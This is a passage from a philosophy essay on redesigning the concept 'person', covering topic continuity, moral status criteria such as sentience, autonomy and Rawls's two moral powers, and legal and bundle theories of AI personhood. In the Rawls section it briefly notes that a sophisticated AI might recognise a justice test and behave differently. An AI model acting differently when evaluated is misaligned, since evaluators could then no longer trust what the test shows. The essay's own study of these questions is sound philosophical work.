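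Strawson's objection works against the consultant, who chose a definition without asking what the family wanted to know. It is weaker as a general objection, because it assumes that the original question was only about what the word already covers. Cappelen imagines an all-knowing god telling us that "torture", as we now use it, does not cover waterboarding. People would still argue about whether waterboarding is torture, because they care about what the word ought to cover. Similarly, few campaigners on either side of the debate over whether a fetus is a person would give up if they learned that the current meaning of "person" did not support their view.

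In her chapter in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020, edited by Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett), Thomasson answers the objection by looking at what words do for people. One function of "marriage" is to mark close relationships that a society wants to protect with a special legal status. When legislators extended the word to same-sex couples, they changed what it covers, but it kept that function and arguably served it better. On this view, they were still talking about marriage.

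Cappelen doubts that words have functions in any informative sense. He argues that "salmon" lets people talk about salmon, and that beyond this they use it for all sorts of things. Thomasson replies that dogs also do all sorts of things with their mouths, yet biologists can still explain what a dog's mouth is for. On one account she favours, a word's function is whatever it has done for people, or for some of them, that explains why they kept it.

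That answer works well for "marriage" if the word has one main function, but "person" has several. If a philosopher redefines a person as a being that can be held responsible, people can still use the word to help decide whom to blame, but no longer to help protect babies. Whether the philosopher has changed the subject depends on which function the listener had in mind.

McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, make room for this by treating continuity of topic as a matter of degree, with three dimensions. Suppose someone redefines "person" as "sentient being":

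- **Communication.** Can people still understand one another, avoid quarrels that are only about words, and report what others said before the change? Not easily. "The fire killed forty persons" might now be about hens.
- **Representation.** Does the word still cover roughly the same things, or at least let people talk about what mattered to them? Newborns stay in. Hens join them, and permanently unconscious patients drop out.
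- **Inference.** Do the usual inferences still work? "She's a person, so ask her before you operate" fails for a hen, but it already failed for a newborn.

How much each dimension counts depends on the interests of the people in the conversation. McPherson and Plunkett's example is Peter Railton's proposal to define what is good for someone as, roughly, what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want their actual self to want. Suppose this definition causes no confusion, but people can no longer use "good" to guide their decisions. People who wanted the word for making decisions can rightly say that Railton has changed the topic, while those who mainly wanted smooth discussion can rightly deny it.

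The people in each conversation in this example agree about what they want from the word, but the two sides of the abortion debate don't. One side thinks that what always mattered about persons was being human, and the other thinks it was having a mind. Each can say that the other's definition changes the topic, and McPherson and Plunkett's account offers no way to choose between them. But the dispute matters less on their account, because they treat continuity as only one thing to want from a new definition. People who reclaim a slur, for example, may be glad to break with its old meaning. Showing that a definition of "person" changes the topic therefore identifies a drawback, which the definition's benefits might outweigh.

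### An old word or a new one

Chalmers distinguishes giving an old word a new meaning from introducing a different word for the new concept. Strawson's objection, that redefining a term changes the subject, applies mainly to the first. Someone who coins a word can admit to changing the subject and add that the new subject is worth discussing.

Chalmers thinks the choice between redefining an old word and coining a new one hardly matters for theory, because philosophers can say the same things either way. In practice it matters a great deal, because it is hard to get people to use new words, and old ones already have prestige and an established place in law and custom. A government could have given same-sex couples "civil unions" with some of the same rights, but the new phrase would have lacked the associations and legal roles of "marriage". However, redefining an old word causes confusion,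 because the old and new meanings circulate together. A common compromise is to add a prefix to the old word, as the philosopher Ned Block did when he introduced "access consciousness" for one strand of what people mean by "consciousness". The term "legal person" works in a similar way.

This gives a rough rule for "person". If a group of researchers needs a term for deciding which organoid experiments are acceptable, a new word is better, because it has no misleading associations and the group is small enough to learn it. Campaigners who want constitutional rights for chimpanzees have reason to fight over the meaning of "person", because no existing constitution contains a new term.

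### Asking what the term is for

Thomasson's method, which she sets out in the volume by Burgess and colleagues, begins with what she calls reverse engineering. A programmer who finds an unfamiliar piece of malware may have no record of who wrote it or why, but can work out its function from what it does. Similarly, a philosopher can ask what people can do with a word that they would do less well without it, and can use the word's history as a clue. The next step is to ask whether people still want that done. They might want to keep the function, drop it or add another. Only then does Thomasson turn to the design, which means finding the rules of use that would best serve the functions that remain. Nobody can choose between a speedboat and a cargo ship without knowing what the boat is for. (Thomasson thinks this also answers the charge that such choices are arbitrary.)

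The history of "person" shows why it is worth asking whether people still want a term's functions served. In Roman law the word assigned rights and also withheld them from slaves. Both functions help explain why those in power kept the word in that form, but only assigning rights is worth preserving. Thomasson notes that a word, like a weapon, can have a function without benefiting everyone.

Her paper *Conceptual engineering* adds that the test of success depends on what was wrong with the old term. If the old term leads to paradoxes, the new one should remove them. If it fails at its task, the new one should succeed, and if it does harm, the new one should interrupt the harmful inferences and behaviour. Sometimes nothing was wrong with the old term, but a new task has come up, such as deciding the moral status of organoids. A proposal that removes the sorites paradox fails the test for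 harm if it still leads hospital staff to neglect people with dementia.

The closest precedent for redefining "person" is the redefinition of "death". Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser, whose account Thomasson follows, point out that people use the word to decide when to stop treatment, begin a funeral and pay survivors' benefits. For a long time, checking for breathing and a pulse was enough. Ventilators made this unreliable, and transplant surgery made the exact time of death important, so the vague concept needed sharpening. Some doctors then proposed definitions that would let them remove organs sooner. Gert and colleagues accused them of considering only how "death" is connected with other medical terms and forgetting about inheritance, mourning and other nonmedical matters.

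They concluded that it is almost never right to redefine a common word to change one practice. Thomasson takes this as advice to be careful rather than as a rule. Changing a word should normally disturb the other practices that rely on it as little as possible, but sometimes a whole set of terms needs to go, as when societies abandoned the vocabulary of "quadroon" and "octoroon" that former slaveholding states had used to rank people by ancestry. The advice certainly applies to "person", because a definition written to settle a dispute about embryo research could also affect inheritance, murder charges and the care of people in comas.

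### Whose needs?

Queloz agrees that concepts should be justified by what they do, but thinks the starting point should be the needs they meet rather than people's goals. People can give up a goal whenever they like, and they may not know what they need. A need arises from a combination of what people care about, what they can do and their circumstances. Queloz compares this with a student who needs a scholarship because she wants to study, cannot pay and lives where universities charge fees. If any of these changes, the need may go away.

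In hospitals, a successor to "person" must protect patients when the evidence of their awareness is unclear. Nearly everyone cares about not killing someone who is still aware, but nobody can observe another's awareness directly, and doctors often misjudge it. Intensive care also now keeps alive patients who would once have died within hours. If a reliable awareness scanner existed, hospitals could use a narrower term. A paramedic at a car crash instead needs a term that anyone can apply in a second. "Living human" will do, even if it doesn't explain what makes killing wrong.

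Queloz also warns that people sometimes need a vague concept, or two conflicting concepts, rather than a precise one. A parliament whose members disagree about embryos can still pass a law that protects "every person" from being killed, and most cases under that law can be decided without settling whether embryos are persons. The vagueness of "person", which Carnap would count as a defect, makes the parliament's agreement possible.

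If we judge a term by its users' needs, we may overlook its consequences for the beings it classifies. A concept of a person that left out slaves served the needs of slaveholders well. Queloz answers that a concept has authority over us only if it serves concerns we would still endorse after thinking carefully about their merits and how we came to have them. We can hope that the slaveholder's concern fails that test. But judging needs this way depends on a further moral judgement about concerns, and a mouse or a fetus takes no part in making it. So a specification for "person" should include a requirement to consider the interests of beings that cannot object.

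### The jobs of "person"

Thomasson lists "person" among the words that people use to assign rights and responsibilities. People use it in at least four such ways: to mark who may not be killed or used, who can give consent, who can be blamed, and who counts as an equal. One term can serve two of these uses only if the same beings qualify for both, on the same grounds and to the same degree. The table shows which beings most people would probably say qualify for each use, though Warren would dispute the answers about newborns.

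| Job | What it depends on | Newborn | Nine-year-old | Adult with advanced dementia | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May not be killed or used | Whether doing so would wrong the being | Yes | Yes | Yes | To some extent |
| Can consent | Understanding this choice and communicating a decision | No | To small things | To few things | No |
| Can be blamed | Knowing that an act is wrong and being able to hold back | No | To some extent | Rarely | No |
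| Counts as an equal | Whether its interests weigh as much as anyone's | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

One term can both protect beings and mark equals, except in the last column. Many people think it wrong to kill a chimpanzee without a very good reason, but few would consider it their equal. The term can still do both jobs if it is reserved for beings owed full protection. "Moral patient" can cover the others, since it implies that a being matters without implying how much.

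Consent and blame cannot share that term without leaving out newborns, and they cannot easily share a term with each other. A nine-year-old who hits his sister deserves some blame, but he can't consent to an operation. The evil demon that Beauchamp imagines could understand a contract and agree to it, but it has no moral motives, so it is doubtful whether blaming it would make sense. The abilities that consent and blame require also vary with the occasion. A woman with dementia may be able to choose her clothes but not to sell her house. Ordinary language already has "competent" and "responsible", and both words lead people to ask "to do what?" or "for what?", which "person" does not.

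An AI agent that reasons about justice makes the division more pressing. It might understand a proposal and explain why an act is wrong better than most adults can, and still feel nothing. If one word is used for all these purposes, someone impressed by the agent's reasoning will infer that it would be wrong to switch it off, and someone sure it feels nothing will infer that it cannot be responsible for anything. Either conclusion may be right, but neither follows from its premise.

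Separating the jobs is complicated because protecting an ordinary adult from being used partly depends on consent: using an adult largely means doing something to them without it. A newborn can neither give nor refuse consent, so a term that protects both must define "using" without mentioning consent, for example as sacrificing a being's interests for someone else's benefit.

A specification for the term that protects beings and marks them as equals might then look like this:

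1. It covers every healthy adult and every newborn.
2. It has no degrees, so nobody it covers counts for more than anyone else.
3. Doctors and courts can apply it with evidence they can get, and know what to do when the evidence is unclear.
4. It implies nothing about whether a being can consent or take the blame.
5. A doctor can explain it to a family without comparing the patient with a healthy adult.
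6. The feature it depends on could help to explain why killing the being would wrong the being itself.

It doesn't matter whether the term tracks human shape, language or having a name. The listed requirements are hard to satisfy together. To cover newborns, the term must depend on something newborns have. If it depends on a present mental capacity, such as being able to feel pain, then it also covers hens, and because the term has no degrees, hens get the same status as humans. If it depends on being human, it's hard to see how that explains why killing is wrong. If it depends on what a newborn will become, a fetus may qualify as well. Anyone who finds all these results unacceptable has to give up a requirement or find a feature that avoids them.

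### Splitting an inconsistent concept

The philosopher Kevin Scharp used a similar division to deal with the concept of truth. Two rules seem to govern the word "true". The first lets us infer from a claim that the claim is true, so if snow is white, then "snow is white" is true. The second lets us infer the reverse, so if "snow is white" is true, then snow is white. Together, these rules lead to a contradiction when applied to the sentence L, which is "L is not true".

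1. Suppose that L is true. By the step down, L is not true. So the supposition is false, and L is not true.
2. But "L is not true" is L itself. By the step up, L is true.

So L is both true and not true. Deriving this contradiction requires both rules, so Scharp replaces truth with ascending truth, which obeys only the step up, and descending truth, which obeys only the step down. The contradiction then cannot be derived for either concept. The two concepts agree on ordinary sentences such as "snow is white" and differ only on paradoxical ones like L.

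"Person" can be made to look very similar. People tend to accept that every baby is a person and also, following Locke, that a person is a being that can reason. Together these imply that babies can reason. One could assign the first rule to a term for protected beings and the second to a term for reasoning beings. Both terms would apply to a healthy adult, but only the first would apply to a baby, the case that caused the problem.

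Both rules for "true" seem indispensable, which is why the contradiction is so hard to escape. "Person" is different, because English speakers have already dropped the rule that persons must reason. The case for splitting "person" therefore depends mainly on people using the word for several purposes that have different requirements. Chalmers would usually keep the old concept alongside the new ones, since a concept that is bad for one purpose may be fine for another, as "person" is for stating how many people a lift holds.

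### Getting a new term adopted

Designing a term is much easier than getting people to use it, which Cappelen thinks may be impossible to do deliberately. On his externalist view of language, a word's meaning depends not only on what is in speakers' heads but also on how people introduced the word, how it passed from one speaker to another, and where speakers got their information. To change a meaning on purpose, someone would have to know all this and how it combines to fix what the word refers to. Cappelen concludes that "we don't have this information and never will".

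Thomasson replies that this makes meaning needlessly mysterious. Words, like forks, are artefacts with norms of use. Part of what makes something a fork rather than a comb is how people are supposed to use it. Some of a word's norms cover when to apply it, and others cover what to infer or do once it applies. Changing a word's meaning therefore means changing its norms, and researchers know something about how social norms change. People follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who don't, so a reformer has to change those expectations. Historical linguists also know some of the usual ways meanings broaden, narrow and drift.

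This shows that meanings can change, which Cappelen never denied. It is less clear that anyone can steer them, and Thomasson accepts that how a particular word will change isn't entirely predictable. Chalmers takes a position in between, arguing that changing usage is enough. If everyone uses "marriage" as if it covers same-sex couples, it makes little practical difference whether some fact about the word's history means that, strictly, it still doesn't. But Chalmers, who has occasionally got small academic communities to adopt a phrase, reports that such attempts fail much more often than they succeed.

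Success therefore seems most likely in a small group or with an institution's backing. A hospital can change its forms, and a legislature can define a word for the purposes of an Act, but nobody can control how people use a word in everyday conversation. A specification should state whose usage it is meant to change and cover the transition. In her chapter for Burgess and colleagues, Rachel Sterken describes the misunderstandings that arise while only some people use a word in its new sense, and argues that they can do good because the shock makes listeners stop and think about the word. That may work in a seminar, but if a doctor who has adopted a new definition writes "not a person" in a patient's notes and the night nurse reads it in the old sense, the misunderstanding could harm the patient.

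Another question is who is entitled to make the change. McPherson and Plunkett mention that perhaps only authorised legislators may alter the meaning of certain legal terms. Queloz describes how an authoritarian government can promote a definition of "legitimate" that it is sure to satisfy, so that its citizens reach the desired conclusion while believing that they have made up their own minds. A definition of "person" could be abused in the same way. An insurer that pays for long-term care would save money if the word stopped covering unconscious patients, and a company that sells chatbots might gain or lose a great deal depending on whether the word covered chatbots.

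Narrowing the old word is the most dangerous change, because everyone the new definition excludes may lose rights that existing laws give to "persons", without anyone having voted to remove those rights. Coining a new term for research removes no one's rights until somebody writes the term into a rule. It is reasonable to let philosophers and doctors coin their own terms, but to leave any narrowing of "person" in law to a legislature or court that has to give its reasons in public.

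## Replacing "person" with a single capacity

The most direct way to replace "person" is to name one or a few capacities and give every being that has them what philosophers often call full moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, this status means above all that others may not kill the being or experiment on it, even to save several others like it. There may be exceptions when a very large number of lives is at stake, but the pleasure someone would get from killing the being never counts in favour of doing so.

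Most people give this status to infants and people with severe cognitive impairments as well as to ordinary adults, and think most animals have less. They disagree about fetuses, permanently unconscious humans and great apes. A good choice of capacity would at least explain the judgments they share, but the encyclopedia's survey suggests that no existing theory fully does.

### Sentience

Sentience, the capacity for good or bad feelings, is narrower than consciousness. A being that saw colours but never liked or disliked anything would be conscious without being sentient.

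The Australian philosopher Peter Singer has made the best-known case for basing moral status on sentience. He argues that a being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that equal interests deserve equal weight whoever has them. In his view, species is no better a reason than race to discount an interest, so a given amount of pain matters as much in a pig as in a human.

Newborns and chimpanzees meet this criterion, and rivers don't. A patient in a permanent vegetative state doesn't meet it if the diagnosis is right, and a 12-week fetus probably cannot feel anything yet. Nobody knows whether a brain organoid or an AI agent feels anything, and in some cases there may be no fact to know.

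The main difficulty is explaining why killing a human is so much worse than killing a mouse if both are sentient. Singer and the American philosopher Jeff McMahan reply, on different grounds, that death is very bad for an ordinary adult but not for most animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this could give people a stronger reason to save an adult than a rabbit even if the two had the same moral status. Similarly, a doctor has a stronger reason to treat a broken leg than a bruise, whoever the patients are.

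But this reply makes the wrongness of killing depend on mental abilities that also vary among humans. Singer accepts this, and in *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009) he argues for replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals. Clarke and Savulescu add in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) that some animals can enjoy and suffer more than some severely impaired humans, so equal consideration would sometimes put the animals first. Sentience is a good criterion for being a moral patient, but anyone who wants all humans to be equals needs something else to explain why they are.

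### Autonomy and rational agency

A being has rational agency if it can govern its actions by reasoning about what to do. Autonomy, in Immanuel Kant's sense, also requires the ability to choose one's own ends and to act on principles one recognises as right. Kant thought that this ability gives a being dignity, so that others must never treat it merely as a means. This explains, as sentience does not, why deceiving a woman into taking part in a painless experiment wrongs her. The deception bypasses her decision about whether to take part, which is a decision a hen cannot make.

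The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes two other ways capacities of this kind might give a being full moral status. One is based on interests. Someone who can think about her own future can care about it, and so has more to lose by dying. The other is based on contractualism, the view that morality consists of principles people can justify to one another. On this view, the capacities that matter are those a being needs to give and demand justifications. Theorists also choose different capacities. Clarke and Savulescu's list includes the capacities to will, to plan for the future, to be self-aware, to care, and to take part in communal relationships.

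A healthy adult has autonomy on all of these accounts, while a newborn, a fetus, an unconscious patient, an organoid and a river have it on none. A chimpanzee can plan but probably can't ask whether its aims are worth having, so it counts as autonomous only on an undemanding version. An AI agent might count as autonomous even if it felt nothing, as long as its reasoning really governed what it did.

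### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

The humans whom autonomy leaves out provide the standard argument against it:

1. If full moral status requires autonomy, no being without autonomy has full moral status.
2. Newborns lack autonomy, and so do some people with cognitive disabilities.
3. These humans have full moral status.
4. So full moral status does not require autonomy.

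Critics of animal research use the same comparison for a different purpose. Scientists are allowed to perform painful and often lethal experiments on other primates if the benefit to human health is large enough. They cannot enrol a cognitively disabled person in potentially harmful research unless that person is likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and a legal representative consents. These limits apply even if the person understands the research no better than the animal does, so a lack of understanding cannot justify using the animal.

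The second premise is harder to establish for disabled people than for newborns. The philosopher Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that anyone's disability completely prevents these capacities from developing. McMahan replies that the brain develops continuously and can stop developing at any stage, so in some humans it very likely stops too early for these capacities to form. Both may be right, because such people could exist even if no one can reliably identify them.

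One response is to choose a less demanding capacity, such as the ability to care, love or communicate. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum propose that a child has a higher moral status if it can take part in incomplete versions of adult activities with someone raising it, as when a toddler "helps" to bake a cake. This covers many more humans, but not those with the most severe impairments, and less demanding capacities may also include some animals.

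Another option is to count potential, since most newborns will learn to reason. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that having the potential for a quality doesn't entitle anyone to be treated as if they already had it. A first-year medical student, for example, isn't entitled to operate. Counting potential also includes fetuses and excludes people who never had the potential to reason. S. Matthew Liao instead proposes counting the genetic basis for moral agency, which covers nearly everyone but also almost all human embryos. Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Surovell would count beings that could have had the usual human capacities but for bad luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares status granted on this basis to "a consolation prize for a near miss", and DeGrazia asks why bad luck should confer status.

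Some philosophers appeal instead to the species. T. M. Scanlon, for example, includes every being of a kind that normally has the relevant capacities. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, rejects this "nature-of-the-kind" argument because he thinks moral status must depend on what an individual is like. His best-known counterexample is a "superchimp" that has the mind of a ten-year-old child because of gene editing. It would be absurd to deny it a child's status because other chimpanzees are less clever. But this example shows only that full status does not require belonging to a clever species. Membership could still be sufficient, although it would remain unclear why other humans' abilities should improve a newborn's standing.

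Another argument appeals to relationships. Parents have special duties to their disabled child, and strangers must respect those duties. But this leaves the child poorly protected if the parents die. A more promising proposal is to presume, perhaps irrebuttably, that every human has full moral status, because people underestimate disabled humans and a mistake would be terrible. Treating people as members of the moral community can also help them develop the abilities to take part in it. This presumption would be a good rule for a hospital, but it explains why doctors should act as if a patient has full moral status and does little to explain why the patient has it. It also fails for babies with anencephaly, who are born without most of the brain.

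The remaining possibility is to deny the third premise. McMahan once suggested an intermediate status for both infants and the most intelligent animals. In *Valuing the Lives of People with Profound Intellectual Disabilities*, Brison (2021) shares the aim of improving the standing of animals but argues that comparing them with disabled people doesn't achieve it. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas say they are more certain that all humans are equals than that any argument against this is sound. Their certainty is some evidence for equality, but many people have been certain about moral hierarchies that were wrong.

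None of these replies justifies making autonomy a requirement for protection without adding something else. Autonomy could still be sufficient for full moral status, while some beings have that status for other reasons.

### Rawls's two moral powers

The American philosopher John Rawls wanted a conception of the person that people could share without agreeing about minds or souls. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls argued that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and morality, so the rules they live under should not depend on any disputed doctrine. He based their equality on two "moral powers":

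- **A sense of justice** is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act *from* them rather than merely in accordance with them.
- **A conception of the good** is a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. The second power is the capacity to form such a view, revise it and rationally pursue it.

For Rawls, all and only those with both moral powers to a minimum degree are full and equal members of society in questions of political justice. Having more of either power makes no difference, just as every point inside a circle is equally inside it.

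In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) explain why these two powers belong together. A being with no sense of justice could not be relied on to keep to fair terms, and one with no conception of the good would have no reason to cooperate, because doing so would not advance anything it wanted. They then argue that an AI system could have both powers without feeling anything.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar divide the sense of justice into parts. Understanding principles and applying them to cases are intellectual skills, and neither seems to need feeling. Acting from the principles looks harder to do without feeling, because it suggests a heartfelt commitment. But Rawls introduced this condition to exclude people who obey the rules only while it suits them, since a society of such people would break down when the balance of power changed. On this reading, he needed people to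 have a commitment that holds even when breaking the rules would benefit them. Researchers could test an AI system for this commitment by placing it in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and checking whether it applied the same principles in both. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently.

An AI system could also describe what it values, revise the description and act on it. A critic who shares Blumenthal-Barby's doubt about the film robot Tom may object that nothing can be good *for* a system without feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that an artist who cares about her work and not at all about her own happiness still has a conception of the good. Rawls, too, based justice on primary goods, which are all-purpose means such as rights and income, and did not weigh citizens' claims by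 how strongly they felt. An AI system devoted to science could use an income to buy computing power.

This makes a good case that Rawls's theory, as he stated it, doesn't require sentience. The spreadsheet objection is harder to dismiss. The artist may not care about happiness, but losing her paintings could still hurt her. If she had no experiences at all, it would be much less clear that the loss was bad for anyone. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say it would be paternalistic to tell a being that can specify its own good that it has none. But only a being with a good of its own can be treated paternalistically, and the critic doubts that the system has one.

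Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any present AI system has the two powers. They say that language models can analyse moral problems well but don't act on their analysis consistently enough, and that the idea of a model pursuing its own good over something like a human lifetime is "presently fanciful". So being able to reason about justice would not be enough for an AI agent to qualify.

### Should persons also have to be sentient?

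Rawls's followers could exclude such systems by adding sentience as a third condition. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar offer several arguments against this.

Citizens might agree that persons must be sentient and still disagree about which machines are sentient, so requiring sentience would bring back the disputes that Rawls was trying to avoid. The requirement would also be unfair. AI systems might work alongside humans for years, obey the rules and help to produce a surplus. The humans could then keep all of it because the systems feel nothing, and no argument or good behaviour could change that. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that nobody could justify this arrangement to the systems, even though the systems can give and assess justifications.

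A third argument is that requiring sentience would give too much weight to a small change. Suppose an upgrade gives a system with both powers about as much feeling as a shrimp has. If sentience were required, the upgrade would raise the system from the status of a chair to that of a citizen. This sounds absurd, but any condition can look trivial if it is the last one a being meets. A tiny improvement in a system's sense of justice could produce the same leap under Rawls's original conditions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can answer that a sense of justice helps a being cooperate and sentience doesn't. That may be true, but then the shrimp comparison adds little to their argument about cooperation.

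Requiring more than minimal sentience creates new problems. If the threshold were near the human level, a system as sentient as a dolphin might fall just below it and have no claim to be a person. If standing rose with sentience, society would have a caste system, and humans with a reduced capacity for pleasure would belong to a lower caste. Finally, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider it illiberal for a state to inspect anyone's inner life before recognising them as an equal, especially when the being cannot prove that it feels anything.

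They set out four options for anyone who accepts that a system without feelings could have the two powers:

1. **Revise.** Add sentience to Rawls's conditions and keep the rest of his approach. This requires an account of sentience that all reasonable citizens could accept, as well as answers to the objections above.
2. **Reject.** Give up Rawls's conception and base personhood on a disputed theory of the mind. The state would then impose that theory on citizens who reasonably disagree with it, which Rawls's liberalism forbids.
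3. **Extend.** Give artificial persons the same rights and duties as human ones. This ignores how different they would be. A system that can copy itself, for instance, makes a mess of "one person, one vote".
4. **Rethink.** Accept them as persons but work out afresh what each kind of person owes the other. Rawls's principles assume people of roughly equal power who need one another, and artificial persons might not fit either description. The cost is that nobody yet knows what the new principles would be.

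Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour the fourth. They also ask whether anyone should create artificial persons in the first place.

The two powers are no better than autonomy at including the humans that autonomy leaves out. Rawls said that the minimum requirement is the capacity, not its realisation, so children qualify through their potential, but this again seems to include the fetus. He postponed the question of people who lack the capacity, which Kittay and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum found unsatisfactory. An AI system that had the two powers but felt nothing could therefore be an equal citizen by right, while a disabled woman who lacks them, but loves music and is frightened of strangers, would depend on a special provision that Rawls never worked out. In his defence, he was describing fair terms between people who cooperate, and never meant to give a complete theory of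 moral status.

### Good behaviour as a condition

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) discuss legal personhood. The law distinguishes natural persons, such as humans, from corporate persons, such as companies. States create companies and can dissolve them, but they recognise natural persons rather than creating them. Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI system might have to meet six criteria to be a natural person: reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity, sentience or consciousness, a robust inclination to act on appropriate moral principles, and the ability to make and keep promises. They leave the final list to lawmakers but say it should require "moral alignment", which the last two criteria describe.

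No human has to pass such a test. A swindler who has broken every promise he made is still a natural person, and Alexander and Simon themselves hold that a state cannot take away a human's personhood.

They could reply that they are following Kant, for whom autonomy includes the ability to act morally. The swindler has this ability but doesn't use it. However, a "robust inclination" to behave well is more than an ability, and the swindler lacks it. Psychopaths may lack even the ability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions them as a group that Kantian and contractualist theories might exclude. Hardly anyone would conclude that psychopaths may be killed or used.

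A better defence might compare AI systems with immigrants. Some countries require evidence of good character from people applying for citizenship but not from those born with it. However, states grant citizenship, whereas natural personhood, on Alexander and Simon's account, exists before the state recognises it. If a ruthless AI system had everything else that makes a being a person, refusing to recognise it would look like a mistake. It is also unclear what should happen if a well-behaved system were recognised and later turned ruthless. The condition would offer no further protection if the system kept its status, but revoking that status would make its personhood much less secure than a human's.

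The case for the condition rests largely on safety, but Alexander and Simon's main argument includes another way to achieve safety. They point out that the law can detain or quarantine dangerous people without denying that they are persons. In their view, it could also require an off-switch for AI persons, because pausing a system and saving its state restricts its liberty without ending its existence. If so, bad behaviour can justify taking away a system's freedom, and there is no need to take away its personhood as well. Keeping promises is still a sensible condition for being trusted with a contract.

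### Comparing the verdicts

The table applies each criterion to the eight test cases and to a human whose disability has prevented autonomy from developing. Alexander and Simon propose moral alignment only for AI systems, but the last column shows what would happen if everyone had to meet it.

| Case | Sentience | Autonomy | Two moral powers | Moral alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
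| Newborn | Yes | No | Only through potential | No |
| Human with a radical cognitive disability | Yes, if conscious | No | No; Rawls left the case open | No |
| Patient in a permanent vegetative state | No, if the diagnosis is right | No | No | No |
| 12-week fetus | Probably not | No | Only if potential counts before birth | No |
| Chimpanzee | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Brain organoid | Unknown | No | No | No |
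| AI agent that reasons about justice | Unknown | If its reasoning governs its actions | If it also acts justly and has its own good | If it reliably behaves well |
| River that is a person in law | No | No | No | No |

Each criterion suits only some uses of "person". Sentience is a good test of whom cruelty laws should protect, but not of who can consent. Autonomy is roughly the right test of who can consent, but a very bad test of who may be killed, because newborns lack it. The two moral powers suit the question of who can help make fair rules, follow them and be blamed for breaking them.

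Combining the criteria doesn't produce a single term that serves every purpose. If full moral status requires both sentience and autonomy, newborns still lack it. If either is enough, both newborns and hens have it.

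## Replacing one status with separate rights and duties

If no single criterion suits every use of "person", lawmakers and ethicists could decide separately who may own property, who may sue, who deserves protection from pain and who can be blamed, without first deciding who is a person.

In a chapter in the volume edited by Burgess and colleagues, the philosophers Ingo Brigandt and Esther Rosario defend this general approach, which they call strategic conceptual engineering. It means designing a concept for one aim while being willing to use a different concept for another. Their main example is gender. For explaining discrimination, they propose a concept of gender as one of several grounds on which societies disadvantage people. For assigning legal rights, they propose one that bases someone's gender only on how they identify, so that it includes trans people. A third concept, meant to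 help people draw strength from their gender identity, includes more of their psychology and their awareness of their social situation. Brigandt and Rosario think we need all three.

If separate rights and duties replace the single status of "person", a doctor can ask whether a patient understands an operation and a researcher can ask whether an organoid feels pain, and their answers need not fit a single definition of "person". The strategy helps less when people disagree about one particular right. Both sides of the abortion debate might accept a law that lets a fetus inherit property after birth and claim compensation for injuries in the womb, but they would still disagree about the right to life. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Utah's code gives "unborn persons" the same right to life as born ones, which its opponents reject.

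### Legal personhood as a bundle

Lawyers already separate rights in this way. The usual definition of a legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. In *Legal Personhood*, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki calls this the Orthodox View and defends a Bundle Theory instead. One problem with the Orthodox View is that cruelty laws arguably give dogs a right not to suffer certain harms, yet lawyers still class dogs as property.

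On the Bundle Theory, legal personhood consists of separate but connected elements, which Kurki calls incidents. Some are passive, such as legal protection of one's life and liberty, the ability to own property, and immunity from being someone else's property. Others are active, such as making contracts and being held responsible for crimes. A sane adult has both kinds, but an infant has only passive ones, because other people administer its rights and nobody holds it responsible for what it does.

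Listing people's separate rights and duties describes the past more exactly than saying that certain humans "were not persons". In the American South before the Civil War, owners could sell their slaves, but prosecutors could charge slaves with crimes, and slaves could appeal their convictions. Under the English doctrine of coverture, a husband permanently acquired his wife's movable goods and managed her land, but needed her agreement to dispose of the land.

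On this account, legal personhood is a cluster concept, like Jane English's concept of a person, so it is also unclear how many incidents a being needs to qualify. The vagueness matters less for legal personhood, because a lawyer can list the being's rights and duties directly. Whether the being also counts as a legal person then makes a difference only if a statute or constitution uses the word "person".

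### Ships and rivers

Kurki's theory is about law. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to personhood of every kind. It defines personhood as an addressable bundle of obligations that a community confers on an entity. The obligations are the entity's responsibilities to others and others' duties to it, which are its rights. "Addressable" means that people can identify the entity, communicate with it and make it bear the consequences of what it does. A human is addressable through a body and a name, and a company through its registration and head office.

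The model for splitting a single moral status into separate rights and duties is Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that ownership consists of rights that people can hold separately. For example, a villager might be allowed to graze goats on a field that only someone else can sell.

Maritime law provides a bundle made up almost entirely of responsibilities. Suppose a cargo ship owned by a shell company wrecks a pier, and the courts in the company's country won't cooperate.

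1. Suing the owner would probably achieve nothing, so the pier's operator sues the ship. Lawyers call this an action *in rem*, meaning against a thing.
2. The court arrests the ship, which stops it from leaving.
3. The owner can appear in court to defend the ship and settle the claim.
4. If nobody appears, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and pay the operator from the proceeds.

A court can treat a ship as a defendant without anyone believing that the ship is conscious. It does so because the ship is valuable and the court can reach it but not its owner.

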